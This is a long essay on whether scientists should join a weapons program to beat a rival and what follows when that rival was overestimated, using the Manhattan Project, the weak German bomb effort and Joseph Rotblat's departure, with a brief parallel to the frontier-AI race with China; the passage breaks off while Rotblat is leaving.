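# Joining an arms program to beat a rival, and what follows when the rival was overestimated

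## What does it mean to join a weapons program only because of a rival?

Scientists have often worked on weapons they disliked because they feared that an enemy would build them first. Under this rival-threat justification, taking part in a dangerous program is right because a feared adversary would otherwise get the technology first. Anyone who joins for that reason alone takes part conditionally, since the case for taking part could lapse if the reason no longer applied.

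The classic case is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States, with British and Canadian participation, built the first atomic bombs. It ran from 1942 to 1946 under Major General Leslie Groves of the US Army, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost almost $2 billion at the time. Physicists designed the bomb at Los Alamos, a laboratory in New Mexico under J. Robert Oppenheimer. Many of the scientists who started the work, several of them refugees from Nazi rule, did so because they feared a German bomb. Germany never built one, and its effort was far smaller than they had supposed.

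The present-day case is AI. American companies compete to train frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Some people who do this work believe the technology could cause a catastrophe, and one reason they give for doing it anyway is that China would otherwise take the lead. Estimates of how far China trails have changed repeatedly. Unlike bombs, AI models are sold to the public, so their builders usually have motives besides rivalry. But the argument that a rival will get ahead has the same structure in both cases and can fail at the same points.

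### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the argument needs all of the following:

1. The rival is trying to build the thing.
2. The rival could succeed first, or soon.
3. That would be very bad.
4. Our program would prevent the rival's success or offset it.
5. This person's work helps our program.
6. The harm our program does is smaller than the harm it averts.

At the start of the war there was little evidence that Germany was trying to build a bomb. Einstein (1939), in the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* to President Roosevelt, offered two signs: Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and a senior German official's son was a physicist at the Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham whose calculations prompted the British bomb project, had even less evidence.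 Frisch and Peierls (1940), in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, admitted that they had no information that anyone else had had the same idea. They thought Germany might well be developing the weapon, since the theory was in print, but that it was also quite possible nobody there had realized it could be done. They suggested monitoring activity at the uranium mines, German purchases of uranium abroad, and the whereabouts of a Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separating isotopes.

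They used their own physics to estimate the timing. They thought that about a pound of separated uranium would make a bomb and that separating it might, with luck, take several months. They concluded that Britain should start at once, because by the time it learned of a finished German bomb it would be too late to begin. This is a strong argument for joining early, since a scientist who waits for proof of a rival's progress may get it too late to act on it. But the work took years, which was also evidence about how fast Germany could build a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began work on the bomb in Liverpool in late 1939 and moved to Los Alamos in early 1944. He recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that soon after he arrived, the size of the American effort persuaded him that his fear of a German bomb was unfounded.

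Almost everyone on the Allied side agreed that a Nazi bomb would be very bad, but it is much less clear whether an Allied bomb would have offset it. Frisch and Peierls knew of no shelter that would protect people on a large scale, and thought the best reply was a counter-threat with a similar weapon. Rotblat held the same view in 1939 but later came to doubt it. In a text on the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's site, he argued that the threat of retaliation might have deterred a rational leader, but that Hitler, with a bomb and the war lost, would have ordered it dropped on London knowing what would follow. If Rotblat is right, the fourth premise was doubtful even if Germany was about to succeed.

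The fifth premise concerns the individual. In a 1989 interview with the historian Martin Sherwin (*Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), Rotblat said he believed that he had started the British work and felt a special responsibility for it. But Frisch and Peierls soon took up the same problem without his knowledge. At Los Alamos, Rotblat's main job was an experiment on the gamma rays that accompany fission. How much such a contribution matters depends on its replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if that person did not.

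Frisch and Peierls saw that the bomb could hardly be used without killing large numbers of civilians, and thought this might make it unsuitable for Britain. They recommended building it anyway, even if nobody meant to attack with it. The sixth premise, about the harm of the Allies' own program, therefore looked safer in 1940 than it would in 1945, because a bomb kept in storage does far less harm than one dropped on a city.

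An intelligence finding can overturn the premises about what the rival is attempting and how soon it could succeed. It doesn't affect the judgment that a rival's success would be very bad, the theory of how our program would help, or the question of what one person contributes. It changes only part of the sixth premise. If the rival is less likely to succeed, our program can be expected to prevent less harm, but it still causes as much harm as before.

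Let *p* be the probability that the rival gets the weapon, *H* the harm that would follow, *r* the fraction of that harm our program would remove, and *C* the harm our program does. The program is worth having if *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*. Suppose, for illustration, that *H* is 100, *r* is one half and *C* is 5. If the chance of a rival weapon is 30%, the program averts an expected harm of 15 and does 5. If the chance is 2%, it averts 1 and still does 5. The break-even point is 10%. But if *H* is 1,000, a 2% chance is enough to justify the program, which is why evidence that the rival is making little progress rarely persuades people who think its victory would be the end of everything. A single worker accounts for roughly the same share of the harm averted as of the harm done, so one worker's choice matters less than the decision to have the program, but it should go the same way.

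### Deterring, finishing first and keeping a lead

"Before the rival does" can describe several aims, and people who work side by side may not share the same one.

Some people join to deter the rival from using the weapon. This was Rotblat's aim; he told himself that the Allies needed the bomb so that nobody would use it. A deterrent has to exist by the time the rival can make threats, and finishing a close second may be enough.

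Other people join so that their side will build the bomb first, because the only side with the bomb could use it to win the war. Building it second is worth little to them, but their aim ends once either side has the weapon.

The most open-ended aim is to stay ahead of the rival, and of any later rival, for as long as possible, and no single event completes it.

Suppose people in the program learn that the rival is five years behind and has stopped trying. Someone who joined to deter the rival no longer has that reason to take part. Someone who wanted to finish first can slow down, or decide that the race is effectively won. But someone who wanted a lasting lead may be encouraged to continue, because a five-year advantage is what they hoped for and they would not want to lose it.

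After Germany surrendered on May 8, 1945, American officials treated their lead over a different rival, the Soviet Union, as a reason to continue the nuclear weapons program, although the Soviet Union was still an ally. On May 31 the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists who advised on the use of the bomb and on postwar atomic policy, concluded that the United States should try to keep its superiority in nuclear weapons in case international relations deteriorated. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the program, a meeting with industrialists the next day further convinced the committee that the country was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in the plants needed to make bombs. Secretary of War Henry Stimson then told President Truman that, without international agreements, the United States should take advantage of its position by continuing to produce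 as much fissionable material as it could.

A rival's lag shows that a lead is attainable, which is some reason to pursue one, but a country ten years ahead has less need of any one additional physicist. Most of those at the May 31 meeting wanted to protect the American monopoly for the time being, but conceded that the secrets could not be kept for long.

In AI, the democratic-lead argument is the claim that democracies must reach advanced AI before authoritarian states, and that conscientious researchers should help them. "Reach before" could mean finishing first or holding a lasting lead. A researcher who accepts the argument should decide which, because news of a wide capability gap (how far one side's best models trail the other's, usually measured in months) would be a reason to ease off if the goal is to finish first, but to press on if the goal is a lasting lead.

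### Were they wrong to join?

The scientists who joined because of Germany may have been justified in one sense even though the Allies were wrong about Germany. Joining was justified in the evidence-relative sense if it was right given what a person had reason to believe at the time, and in the fact-relative sense if it was right given how things were.

The terms come from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if someone who knew every morally relevant fact would be acting wrongly, in the ordinary sense, by doing it. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if the same would hold for someone who believed whatever the evidence decisively supports, supposing that those beliefs were true. Parfit adds a belief-relative sense, which depends on what the person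 actually believes. A physicist who kept believing in a German bomb by refusing to look at contrary reports would have avoided wrongdoing only in the belief-relative sense.

*A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity* (Kiesewetter 2012) discusses at length Parfit's best-known example, in which rising floodwater traps 100 miners. They are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody knows which. Sending the water down one shaft has an even chance of saving them all or killing them all, while letting it into both will save 90 for certain. Someone who knew where the miners were would flood the empty shaft. The rescuers don't know, so they should flood both, even though they can be sure that this is not the best option on the facts. Starting a bomb project in 1940 was a similar sort of insurance, and the fact that Germany never built a bomb does not show that the decision was foolish.

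Philosophers disagree about how the two senses relate. For Parfit, real reasons come from the facts alone, so a physicist alarmed by a German bomb that was never coming had only an apparent reason to join. Kiesewetter objects that Parfit cannot then explain why the evidence-relative "ought" matters so much to someone making a decision, as Parfit himself says it does. Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty*, rejects the idea that "ought" has several senses here. He imagines Jill, a doctor choosing among three drugs. One is in fact best for her patient, she believes another is, and the evidence points to the third. If an adviser tells her that she ought to give each of them, in a different sense of "ought", she can fairly complain that she still does not know what to prescribe. Zimmerman holds that only one obligation counts and that it depends on the evidence.

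He applies this to self-defense, the nearest parallel to the German bomb. In an example from the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Living with Uncertainty*, Brenda may be justified in killing Alf, although he posed no threat to her, if all the evidence available to her showed a grave risk. Anyone who accepts this should find it fairly easy to accept that Frisch and Peierls were right to recommend a bomb. The justification lasts only as long as the evidence does. If Brenda sees that Alf is unarmed and walking away, she is no longer justified in killing him, however reasonable her fear was a minute before.

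So a scientist could be right to join in 1940 and wrong to stay in 1944 without having made a mistake before the news came. On Zimmerman's view, new evidence changes what a person ought to do. The reviewer of his later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it more natural to say that inquiry often uncovers obligations we had all along, which is why conscientious people bother to inquire. The two accounts may imply different verdicts on the years before the news, but they imply the same verdict on what to do afterwards, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to stay.

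Zimmerman ties a person's obligations to the evidence available to that person, but concedes that he has little to say about what "available" means. This makes his theory hard to apply to a secret program. Rotblat heard in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb, because James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him. A colleague who had not been told may have had different obligations at the time, and the theory leaves open whether that colleague should have asked around.

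### Enough of a reason, and a reason one cannot do without

Someone who learns that the rival is far behind may still have a case for staying, depending on how the rival figured in the argument for joining. A reason is sufficient if it would justify taking part by itself, and necessary if taking part would not be justified without it. The German threat could be either, or both.

For Rotblat, the German threat was both a necessary and a sufficient reason to join. He told Sherwin that fear of the Germans was "the only reason" he worked on the bomb and that he would never have done so otherwise. In the *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay on leaving the project, he wrote that his whole purpose in being at Los Alamos ended when it became evident that Germany had abandoned its effort. Some of his colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany, but they now gave other reasons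 for staying, such as wanting to see whether the theory worked or hoping to shorten the war with Japan. If one of those reasons was enough by itself, the German threat had been sufficient but not necessary for them, and they still had a case for staying once it was gone.

Two reasons for joining may also be enough only when combined. A physicist might join because of both the German danger and the chance to end the war sooner, when neither would have been enough alone. If either reason disappears, the physicist no longer has enough reason to take part, even though they can truthfully say that the other still holds.

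Rotblat's remark to Sherwin is strictly about his motives. A person who joined only out of fear of Germany may also have had a good second reason that played no part in the decision. Another person may be moved by a second reason, such as curiosity, that doesn't come close to justifying work on a weapon that could destroy a city. People inside a program can ask whether they would have been right to join if they had known then that the rival was nowhere close. If not, the rival was a necessary reason, and staying requires a justification that did not exist when they joined.

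## How close was Germany to an atomic bomb, and when did the Allies know?

Germany was never close to a bomb. Its scientists never sustained a chain reaction in a reactor, separated a useful amount of bomb-grade uranium, or worked out in any detail how a bomb would function. The Allies learned this gradually, and some scientists in Britain had reassuring evidence years before the Americans had anything like proof.

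### The German uranium project

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in Berlin in December 1938. By the end of April 1939 the chemist Paul Harteck had told the German army that uranium might make a new kind of explosive, and Abraham Esau, a research official, had brought together a group of physicists known as the Uranium Club. When war broke out, the Army Ordnance Office took over the work and put one of its physicists, Kurt Diebner, in charge. About a hundred scientists in several cities eventually took part, according to a 1992 article in The New York Review of Books. The most eminent was Werner Heisenberg, a theoretical physicist and Nobel laureate, who worked on the design of a reactor.

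A bomb could be made from either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 is an isotope that makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium forms inside a running reactor, and chemists can then extract it. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. The Americans used graphite. The Germans chose heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) in May 1940 because the physicist Walther Bothe had found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The 1992 article treats this as a mistake that set Germany back by years. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) cites newer work suggesting that Bothe measured correctly and that German graphite really was too impure.

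In June 1940 German physicists read in an American journal that element 94, later named plutonium, would form in a reactor. They did very little about it. In February 1942 the Ordnance Office summed up 140 secret papers in a report. Its introduction and conclusion praised the new explosive, but as Popp and colleagues point out, the technical part showed that nobody had worked on it.

By then the army was withdrawing from the project. In December 1941, with the Russian campaign going badly, the authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time to be used in the war, and in early 1942 the Ordnance Office handed the project to the Reich Research Council. In June the scientists met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to matter, encouraged them to continue because of the work's long-term possibilities, and directed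 his funding to the V-2 rocket.

After that, the project was mostly reactor research. Around May 1942, Heisenberg and a colleague in Leipzig had measured a net gain of neutrons in an assembly of 570 kg of uranium and 140 kg of heavy water. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago got a comparable result a few weeks later, so the two countries were level on this one measure. But by December Fermi had over 350 tons of graphite and about 40 tons of uranium metal and oxide, and he achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Heisenberg's last experiment, in the spring of 1945, used about 1.4 tons of heavy water and did not achieve one.

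### Did the German scientists try?

Popp and colleagues estimate the German project's wartime budget at 10 million marks. That was $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, or one five-hundredth of the $2 billion that the Manhattan Project cost. The Americans spent about twice the German budget on electricity for a single uranium-enrichment plant. Heisenberg gave a lower figure, about 5 million marks, in a 1967 interview quoted in Houghton's history of American atomic intelligence, *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013).

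Popp, a physicist, and his co-authors use the American program to estimate what Germany could have done. They rule out a uranium bomb because building one took two thirds of the American program's money and labor. Plutonium was more plausible, since the American plutonium works at Hanford cost about $390 million, roughly half of what Germany spent on the V-2. A determined program might have produced a few plutonium bombs by 1944, but only if it had begun by about mid-1940, and they think even that was very unlikely to succeed. The Allies needed more than five years to get from the Frisch-Peierls memorandum to a test, while Germany would have had four years before the Normandy landings and would probably have had to build its reactors and extraction plants underground to protect them from bombing.

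In mid-1940 Germany had just defeated France and saw no need for an atomic bomb. No German scientist wrote an equivalent of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, which two people had written in a few days and which gave the British government something to act on. Without one, German officials had no basis for deciding to spend billions. The paper concludes that Germany never started a bomb program, rather than starting one that failed.

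Mark Walker, the leading historian of the project, sees the scientists' role differently. He writes, in a passage his critics quote, that whether the Germans tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. The Nazi state did not make the huge industrial effort that a bomb required, but the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had.

Popp and his co-authors agree about the state but sharply disagree about the scientists. Scientists working as hard as they could toward a bomb would at least have calculated how much uranium it needed, and they find no sign that Heisenberg had done so. Such scientists would also have wanted a cyclotron, a particle accelerator that was then the only practical way to make traces of plutonium to study. Germany had captured a working one in Copenhagen, but Heisenberg helped block a plan to bring it to Germany.

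Some of the best evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten of the German scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded them. When they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg suggested that some American dilettante was bluffing, and Hahn said he had not thought a bomb possible for another twenty years. These reactions suggest that they had not spent the war trying to build one. But Diebner remarked that they had always thought they would need two years for one bomb, so they had clearly discussed the idea.

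Popp and his co-authors have the stronger case about what the Germans did, but they say much less about why, and admit that any answer is speculation. Walker and his critics disagree about which premise of the rival-threat justification was false. If Walker is right, Germany was making a modest attempt to build a bomb but could not have succeeded in time; if his critics are right, it was not trying. On either account, the Allies had no real competitor by the time the Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942.

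### Why the physicists were afraid

On June 22, 1942, the same month as the meeting with Speer, the American physicist Arthur Compton wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran US wartime research. He warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew about plutonium, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due.

Compton had very little information about what the Germans were doing, but he and his colleagues thought highly of German physics, in which many had trained. They also knew that Heisenberg had toured the United States in the summer of 1939, turned down several job offers and gone home, apparently out of patriotism. Germany controlled the Czech uranium mines and, after its conquests of 1940, large stocks of Belgian ore and the Norwegian heavy-water plant. Peter Debye had lost control of the leading physics institute in Berlin to the army.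 He reached America in January 1940 and reported that practically every German who knew about atomic physics was going in and out of the building.

All of this was roughly accurate, but it was also what one would expect from a German research project of a hundred people.

Other reports were less reliable. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, passed on a claim that the Germans had already achieved a chain reaction. He had heard it from a friend, who had heard it from the son of a German physicist.

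The Americans had little information about the German program, so they judged it by their own. The chemist Harold Urey reasoned that Germany had a year's head start and that a plant for separating uranium would take the Americans two years, so Germany should have one running by the summer of 1943. Houghton argues that this habit explains when the alarm peaked. Much of the news about Germany was by then two or three years old, but the Americans had made great progress in early 1942, and they assumed the Germans could do whatever they could. In December Bush told the Secretary of War and other senior officials that there was almost no real information, and that Germany might be six months or a year ahead.

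American progress was a poor basis for estimating Germany's position. It gave some reason to worry because it showed that a bomb was possible, but it was no evidence that Germany was spending the money to build one.

### What the British could see

British scientists had started looking earlier. From 1940 the MAUD Committee, which advised the government on whether a bomb was feasible, kept a list of the German physicists who would be essential to a bomb project. It searched for their names in German journals, obtained through neutral countries, and in university lecture lists, because a physicist who was still teaching and publishing on unrelated subjects was probably not designing a bomb full-time.

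Rudolf Peierls, whose memorandum with Frisch had helped to create the committee, studied the journals for the first few years of the war. He concluded that Germany had no crash program, only some atomic research that probably involved Heisenberg and a few others, and found this "on the whole" reassuring. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs, another refugee physicist, went through about six months of German papers and again found little to alarm them. Popp and colleagues count some 500 wartime publications on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals, many by people a bomb project could hardly have done without. Soviet scientists drew the same conclusion as Peierls from a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg published during the war.

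By 1942, one of the two men who had urged Britain to start a bomb program because Germany might be ahead had fairly good evidence, though not proof, that it probably was not. Fuchs noted that one of the German papers could be a deliberate deception, and no careful intelligence officer would have ruled out a German lead based on a library search alone.

The Americans probably never studied the German journals systematically, and they distrusted what they did read. According to Houghton, when they saw German articles on atomic physics that American censors would have stopped, they suspected a trick to make the Allies think Germany had given up. They also took the shortage of secret reports about a German bomb as a sign that Germany was guarding it well. They therefore counted both publication and silence as evidence of a bomb. General Groves made it a rule to assume the worst. Even in March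 1944, when a German paper on the half-life of uranium suggested that Germany was far behind, Oppenheimer cautioned that the ignorance might be feigned.

British intelligence also tracked raw materials, where the signs were more worrying. Germany had seized the largest stock of uranium oxide in Europe and was trying to increase heavy-water production in Norway. But the British found no evidence linking the scientists and materials to an industrial effort large enough to build a bomb. By about 1943 they believed that Germany had no large bomb program, but they kept looking for one, so Britain's knowledge can't be dated to a single day.

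The most dramatic claim about what Britain knew involves Paul Rosbaud, a scientific editor in Berlin who spied for MI6, the British secret service. Arnold Kramish wrote in a 1986 biography, *The Griffin*, that Rosbaud told MI6 the Germans had decided to give up on a bomb. Lustig, in *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, calls the evidence for this understandably thin. In 1986 the US government removed from a physics library 15 letters between Rosbaud and Samuel Goudsmit, the scientist who later investigated the German project for the Americans. When Rosbaud's family sued for his MI6 file, MI6 refused to say whether it had one. Kramish may well be right, but outsiders cannot check what Rosbaud reported or whether anyone in London believed it.

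Popular accounts go further. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that by the summer of 1942 an informant at the Norwegian plant had told the British that its heavy water was going to only two addresses in Germany. It treats this as confirmation that the German work was still experimental, and suggests that sharing the news might have prevented the atomic age.

Two addresses are too little evidence for that conclusion, because they fit the early stage of a big project as well as they fit a small one. A German program built on graphite reactors or uranium enrichment, as the American one mostly was, would not have needed heavy water. Roosevelt had also approved the move from research to production on June 17, 1942, so the American program was going ahead without the news.

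### Heavy water and Bohr's story

Heavy water alarmed the Allies because the only use anyone could think of for such quantities was a chain reaction. The Germans did want it for a reactor, but a reactor was far from enough to build a bomb, and the quantities were small even for a reactor. The Norwegian plant at first made about 10 kg a month, and an improved process eventually raised this to 180 kg. The first American heavy-water reactor needed about 6,300 kg, nearly three years of output at the higher rate, and it was far too weak to make plutonium efficiently.

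The Allies attacked the plant several times anyway. In November 1942, gliders carrying a British-organized raiding party crashed in Norway, and the Germans executed the survivors. In February 1943, a small team of Norwegian commandos got in through a cable duct and blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water, destroying about half a ton of it with no casualties on either side. British intelligence first thought the plant would be out of action for at least two years, then that it would need more than twelve months to become fully effective again, but the Germans had repaired it by April. Groves pressed for bombing, and 140 American bombers hit the site on November 16, 1943. The Germans then decided to move the equipment and the remaining heavy water to Germany. On February 20, 1944, a Norwegian saboteur's explosives sank the ferry carrying them across Lake Tinnsjø. By Houghton's count,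 26 of the 53 passengers and crew drowned.

The raids certainly held back German reactor research. If nobody in Germany was building a bomb, they did not prevent one.

Heisenberg visited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. Heisenberg later suggested that the difficulty of the project had let German physicists tell their government that bombs would not be ready during the war. But in a letter to Heisenberg that he drafted after the war and never sent, Bohr wrote that he had left their conversation with the firm impression that Germany, under Heisenberg's leadership, was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons.

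Bohr escaped from Denmark in 1943, and that December he spoke to Major Robert Furman, who ran Groves's foreign intelligence. There is no transcript, but Houghton reasonably assumes that Bohr gave Furman his version of the meeting with Heisenberg. Bohr was probably the best-placed witness the Americans had met, but even if he had understood Heisenberg perfectly, his account was more than two years old. It predated the army's withdrawal from the German project and the meeting with Speer.

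### From London to Strasbourg

Until 1943 nobody in Washington was responsible for finding out about the German bomb. The scientists knew what to look for but had no training as spies. The intelligence agencies' spies would not have recognized the important facts, and briefing them well enough to do so would have risked giving away the American project. In the late summer of 1943 General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, asked Groves to take over all foreign atomic intelligence.

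In January 1944 Groves's officers set up a regular exchange of information with British intelligence and the British bomb project in London, more than three years after the British had started their own watch. Some information had crossed the Atlantic earlier, including news from British sources, which Urey brought back in December 1941, that Germany was using Norwegian heavy hydrogen. That news made the Americans more worried. The British expected their experience to make them the senior partner in the new exchange, but Groves meant to take what he could and give back as little as possible.

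He also sent his own team to Europe, the Alsos mission. Its soldiers and scientists, led by Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, followed the Allied armies to question scientists and seize papers, beginning in Italy in December 1943. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014) reports that two Italian physicists told the Americans they had done no atomic work for Germany and guessed that a German bomb would take at least ten years. In August 1944 the team reached Paris and found Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory the Germans had used. He thought the Germans had made little progress, but Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, judged that Joliot-Curie knew nothing about what was going on inside Germany. In Belgium, a mining company told Pash that it had shipped more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium to Germany since 1940. In September 1944 this evidence still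 did not settle whether Germany was close to a bomb.

The breakthrough came in Strasbourg, a French city where the Germans had set up a university with several nuclear physicists. Pash entered on November 25, 1944, and found some of them hiding in a hospital, dressed as medical staff. They revealed little, but their papers were far more useful, especially the gossipy letters between colleagues, which Goudsmit began reading when he arrived on December 3. He learned from them that as late as August 1944 the Germans had no self-sustaining reactor, which Fermi had achieved in December 1942, and had separated no significant amount of uranium-235. Goudsmit judged that they were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

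This was more than seven months before the first American test, on July 16, 1945. Bush was in France at the time and accepted the finding at once. General Eisenhower's chief of staff asked him whether the army needed to hurry to end the war before Germany could use an atomic bomb, even if that meant more casualties. Bush replied that the army could take another couple of years if necessary.

### Which date counts?

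Historians disagree about when the Allies learned that there was no threat of a German atomic bomb. Preston (2017) holds that they learned this only shortly before Germany surrendered. Houghton puts the discovery in late 1944, at Strasbourg. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* summarizes the work of the historian Alex Wellerstein, who thinks the Allies learned it gradually.

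Wellerstein's answer fits the evidence best, partly because "the Allies" were many people with different information. Peierls had good grounds to doubt that Germany was close to a bomb by 1942, and British intelligence did by about 1943. Bush was sure by December 1944 that Germany was not close.

Groves took longer to conclude that Germany was not close to a bomb, or at least said he did. On December 18, 1944, when the Allies already had the Strasbourg papers, the American agent Moe Berg attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to shoot Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb. He decided that it was not. In March 1945 Groves wrote only that the Strasbourg material tended to confirm that the Germans were behind. In April his officers found about 1,100 tons of the missing Belgian ore near Stassfurt in central Germany, and he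 told Marshall that this seemed to remove any possibility of a German atomic bomb in the war.

Groves was waiting for certainty, but the rival-threat justification requires much less than that. It depends on how likely the rival is to succeed and how bad that would be. Someone who had joined only because of Germany and had read what Peierls read in 1942 had reason to think a German bomb much less likely than in 1940, though perhaps still likely enough to stay. After Strasbourg, anyone who had seen the papers had reason to think the chance was close to zero.

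Furman had expected the Alsos mission to close down once it established that Germany had made no progress. Instead Washington gave it more staff and equipment, and its main task became keeping German uranium, laboratories and scientists out of Soviet hands. On March 15, 1945, at Groves's request, 612 American bombers destroyed a uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin. The plant lay in the planned Soviet zone, and American troops could not reach it before the Soviet army.

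## Why did Joseph Rotblat leave the Manhattan Project when nearly everyone stayed?

In December 1944, while Goudsmit was reading the Strasbourg letters, Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project. *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary in *Science*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would not get the bomb. Some physicists, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, had refused to join from the start, according to Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*. Rotblat, by contrast, had accepted the German threat as a reason to build the bomb. He worked on it for five years and quit when he decided that the reason no longer held.

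Nearly everything known about Rotblat's reasons comes from him, and he did not publish them until 1985, in an essay called "Leaving the bomb project".

### Joining in Liverpool

Early in 1939 Rotblat, then in Warsaw, realized that splitting uranium might be used to make a bomb. He wrote in the essay, in a passage The Independent later quoted, that his first reflex was to put the idea out of his mind. He was afraid that somebody else would build the bomb, and it did not occur to him that he might build it himself.

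That spring Rotblat moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, and over the summer he settled on deterrence as a reason to work on a bomb, though it did not fully convince him. In August he went back to Poland and showed his calculations to his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein. He asked Wertenstein whether he should do it, as he told Sherwin in the interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Wertenstein could not fault the physics. He said he would not do such work himself, but he refused to advise Rotblat.

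Rotblat got back to Liverpool two days before the war began. His wife, Tola, stayed behind because she was recovering from appendicitis. Germany overran Poland within weeks. That overcame his scruples, and he took his plan to Chadwick.

The fall of Poland showed how strong the German army was, but not how advanced German physics was, and Rotblat had little evidence about the physics. He knew that Germans had done much of the early work on fission, and he had read a German article that ended by mentioning military uses. So when he joined, he had good reason to think a Nazi victory was possible and would be terrible, but he was guessing that Germany was trying to build a bomb.

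### Staying on in doubt

The scale of the American effort made Rotblat doubt the guess soon after he reached Los Alamos. In his 1998 interview with the National Security Archive, he said he could see from the beginning that his reason for coming did not really justify his presence. But he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut, so he kept working, unhappily, for most of the year.

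The worry about a shortcut had some basis. Chadwick told Rotblat that the Germans were building strange structures on the coasts of Normandy and Belgium, and that intelligence officers suspected a plan to fire radioactive material at London. He asked Rotblat whether this was feasible, and Rotblat calculated that Germany could not make enough material to do real damage. That was reassuring, but he learned from the request that people with access to secret reports still took German nuclear work seriously.

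Anyone who stayed because of the small chance that Germany could still build a bomb had no obvious point at which to leave, since nobody at Los Alamos could have proved that no shortcut existed. Rotblat eventually left because he was willing to accept an intelligence report as sufficient evidence.

Rotblat was also becoming uneasy about what the bomb was for. Niels Bohr used to come to his room at eight in the morning to listen to the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he expected between East and West after the war. Until then, Rotblat had thought only about Germany.

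### What did Groves say at dinner?

In March 1944, General Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' home in Los Alamos, where Rotblat was living. According to Rotblat's essay, Groves remarked that the bomb's real purpose was, of course, to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and Rotblat felt that this aim betrayed an ally.

Rotblat's later accounts of Groves's remark vary. In 1989 he told Sherwin that Groves had said "one purpose of this project" was to subdue the Russians. In the interviews Spencer transcribed in *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, it was the "true" purpose. "One purpose" allows that Groves had both Germany and the Soviet Union in mind, as a general easily could, whereas "real" or "true" implies that Germany was a pretext. Rotblat did warn in the essay that he was giving Groves's meaning, not his exact words.

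Nobody else is known to have recorded the remark. Rotblat recalled that Chadwick did not respond to it and that the conversation moved on. He thought he might have mentioned it to one colleague, Martin Deutsch. The dinner was at least possible, because Groves visited Los Alamos twice that March. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, checked the story against the general's movements in a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*. He thinks the later visit, from March 25 to 29, is the likelier one. He also notes that Rotblat was in Groves's office in Washington on February 25, on his way to New Mexico, so Rotblat's memory of arriving in January is probably wrong.

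Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown thought the remark not implausible. Wellerstein agrees, but finds it slightly "too perfect". A memo that Groves wrote a year later gives the story some support. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that Groves and the undersecretary of war agreed in March 1945 that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. The memo doesn't mention the Soviet Union in this connection, but Groves clearly did not regard Germany as the only reason for the bomb. He probably said something like what Rotblat remembered, though "one purpose" is the safer version of the remark.

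Rotblat stayed for about eight months after hearing the remark, although it is often the most memorable part of his story. In e-mails near the end of his life, he told a writer for The New York Review of Books that the remark had shocked him but that he left because of the news about Germany.

### The news, the dossier and the cover story

Chadwick had moved to Washington by the autumn of 1944 but still visited Los Alamos. Rotblat said he decided to leave after Chadwick told him, on a visit that October, of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Sherwin questioned the date, because the Alsos mission did not find proof of this until the end of the year. The article in The New York Review of Books assumes that Chadwick was passing on the Alsos finding.

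October is the more plausible date. British intelligence had believed since about 1943 that Germany had no large bomb program, and Chadwick headed the British team. Goudsmit began reading the Strasbourg papers on December 3, and Rotblat sailed from New York on Christmas Eve. Those dates would have left three weeks for the news to reach Washington and then Los Alamos, and for Rotblat to get permission to leave, cross the country and stay several days with the Chadwicks. If October is right, he left because of a trusted superior's summary of secret reports, which was weaker evidence than the Strasbourg papers.

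Chadwick was unhappy with Rotblat's decision to leave and warned that it would cause unpleasantness with the Americans. He took the request to Captain Peer de Silva, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos, who showed him a thick dossier alleging that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb.

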